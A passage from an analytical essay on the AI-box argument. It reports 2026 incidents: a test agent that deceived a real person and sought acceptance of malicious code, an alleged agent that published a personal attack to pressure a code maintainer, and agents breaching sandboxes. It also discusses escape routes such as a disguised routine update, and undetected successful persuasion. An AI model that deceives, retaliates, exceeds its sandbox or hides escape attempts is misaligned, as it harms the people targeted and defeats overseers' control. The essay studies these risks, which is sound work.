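Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. SC Media reports that the agent wrongly believed the project would give it control of a system in the exercise. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought the situation was fictional. Anthropic responded that the test conditions do not represent any of its production models, according to *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage* by Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare. We can't infer from this case how often agents would do this elsewhere, but it shows that a current system can try to manipulate a real person without instructions to do so.

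In another case, from February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he says the agent then published a personal attack to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its changes. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, 404 Media calls it an "alleged" agent and warns that people have posed as AI agents elsewhere, so a human may have been involved.

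If we count both cases as failed attempts by AI, the interval still runs from 0% to 84%. Shambaugh's experience is more useful as an example of a pressure that the game leaves out. A gatekeeper in the game can refuse and go home, but an agent with internet access can retaliate afterwards. A boxed AI could only threaten to retaliate, unless it had a way to get its words published.

### Breaches that needed no persuasion

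The widely reported breaches of test environments in 2026 happened differently. SC Media, comparing the attack on the AI company Hugging Face with AISI's case, notes that OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in their sandbox. Digital Health Insights describes the year's earlier incidents, including one in which one of Meta's models breached an outside company, as containment failures in which machines attacked machines.

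Gatekeepers may therefore not be the first barrier to fail. This affects the box argument's practical importance but not its truth. A laboratory with insecure software may reduce its total risk more by fixing that software than by training its gatekeepers. But if an AI escapes through a software flaw without trying to persuade its gatekeepers, its escape is no evidence that they would have resisted persuasion.

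The order could also change as laboratories improve their software, because a persistent agent will have more reason to try routes that involve people if technical routes become harder to find. AISI says its agent kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to treat going beyond the exercise as the only way to succeed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because it also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

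Persuasion and technical weaknesses can also work together. The prisoners at Clinton used persuasion to get tools, and the agent used it to try to get malicious code accepted. Both asked for something less than release. The rules of the AI-box game make the request that matters easy to recognise, because only a deliberate decision to release the AI counts. A laboratory employee might instead be asked to approve what looks like a routine software update. His resolve never to open the box would offer little protection if he didn't realise that the update would open it.

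### Successes that nobody would notice

Failed attempts at persuasion are probably easier to discover than successful ones. AISI's investigation began because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and Demir's warning left a public record of the attempt. If the maintainer had accepted the code without challenging it, the change might have looked like any other contribution until it caused harm. Similarly, a prisoner's deception might go unnoticed if everyone takes the result for a clerical error.

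Suppose agents try to persuade 100 people and succeed with 30 of them. If investigators discover nine in ten of the failures but only one in ten of the successes, they will know of 63 failures and 3 successes, an apparent success rate of about 5% instead of 30%. Announcements of AI-box games probably have the opposite bias, but nobody knows the size of either bias, so combining the two kinds of evidence would not make the errors cancel.

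AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. The audit could produce a more useful rate if it counted every attempt to persuade a person, including the successful ones, and recorded what the agent asked for. The results would still describe present systems, none of which is a superintelligence. But a confirmed success against a forewarned person with something real to lose would be better evidence about real boxes than another dozen role-plays.
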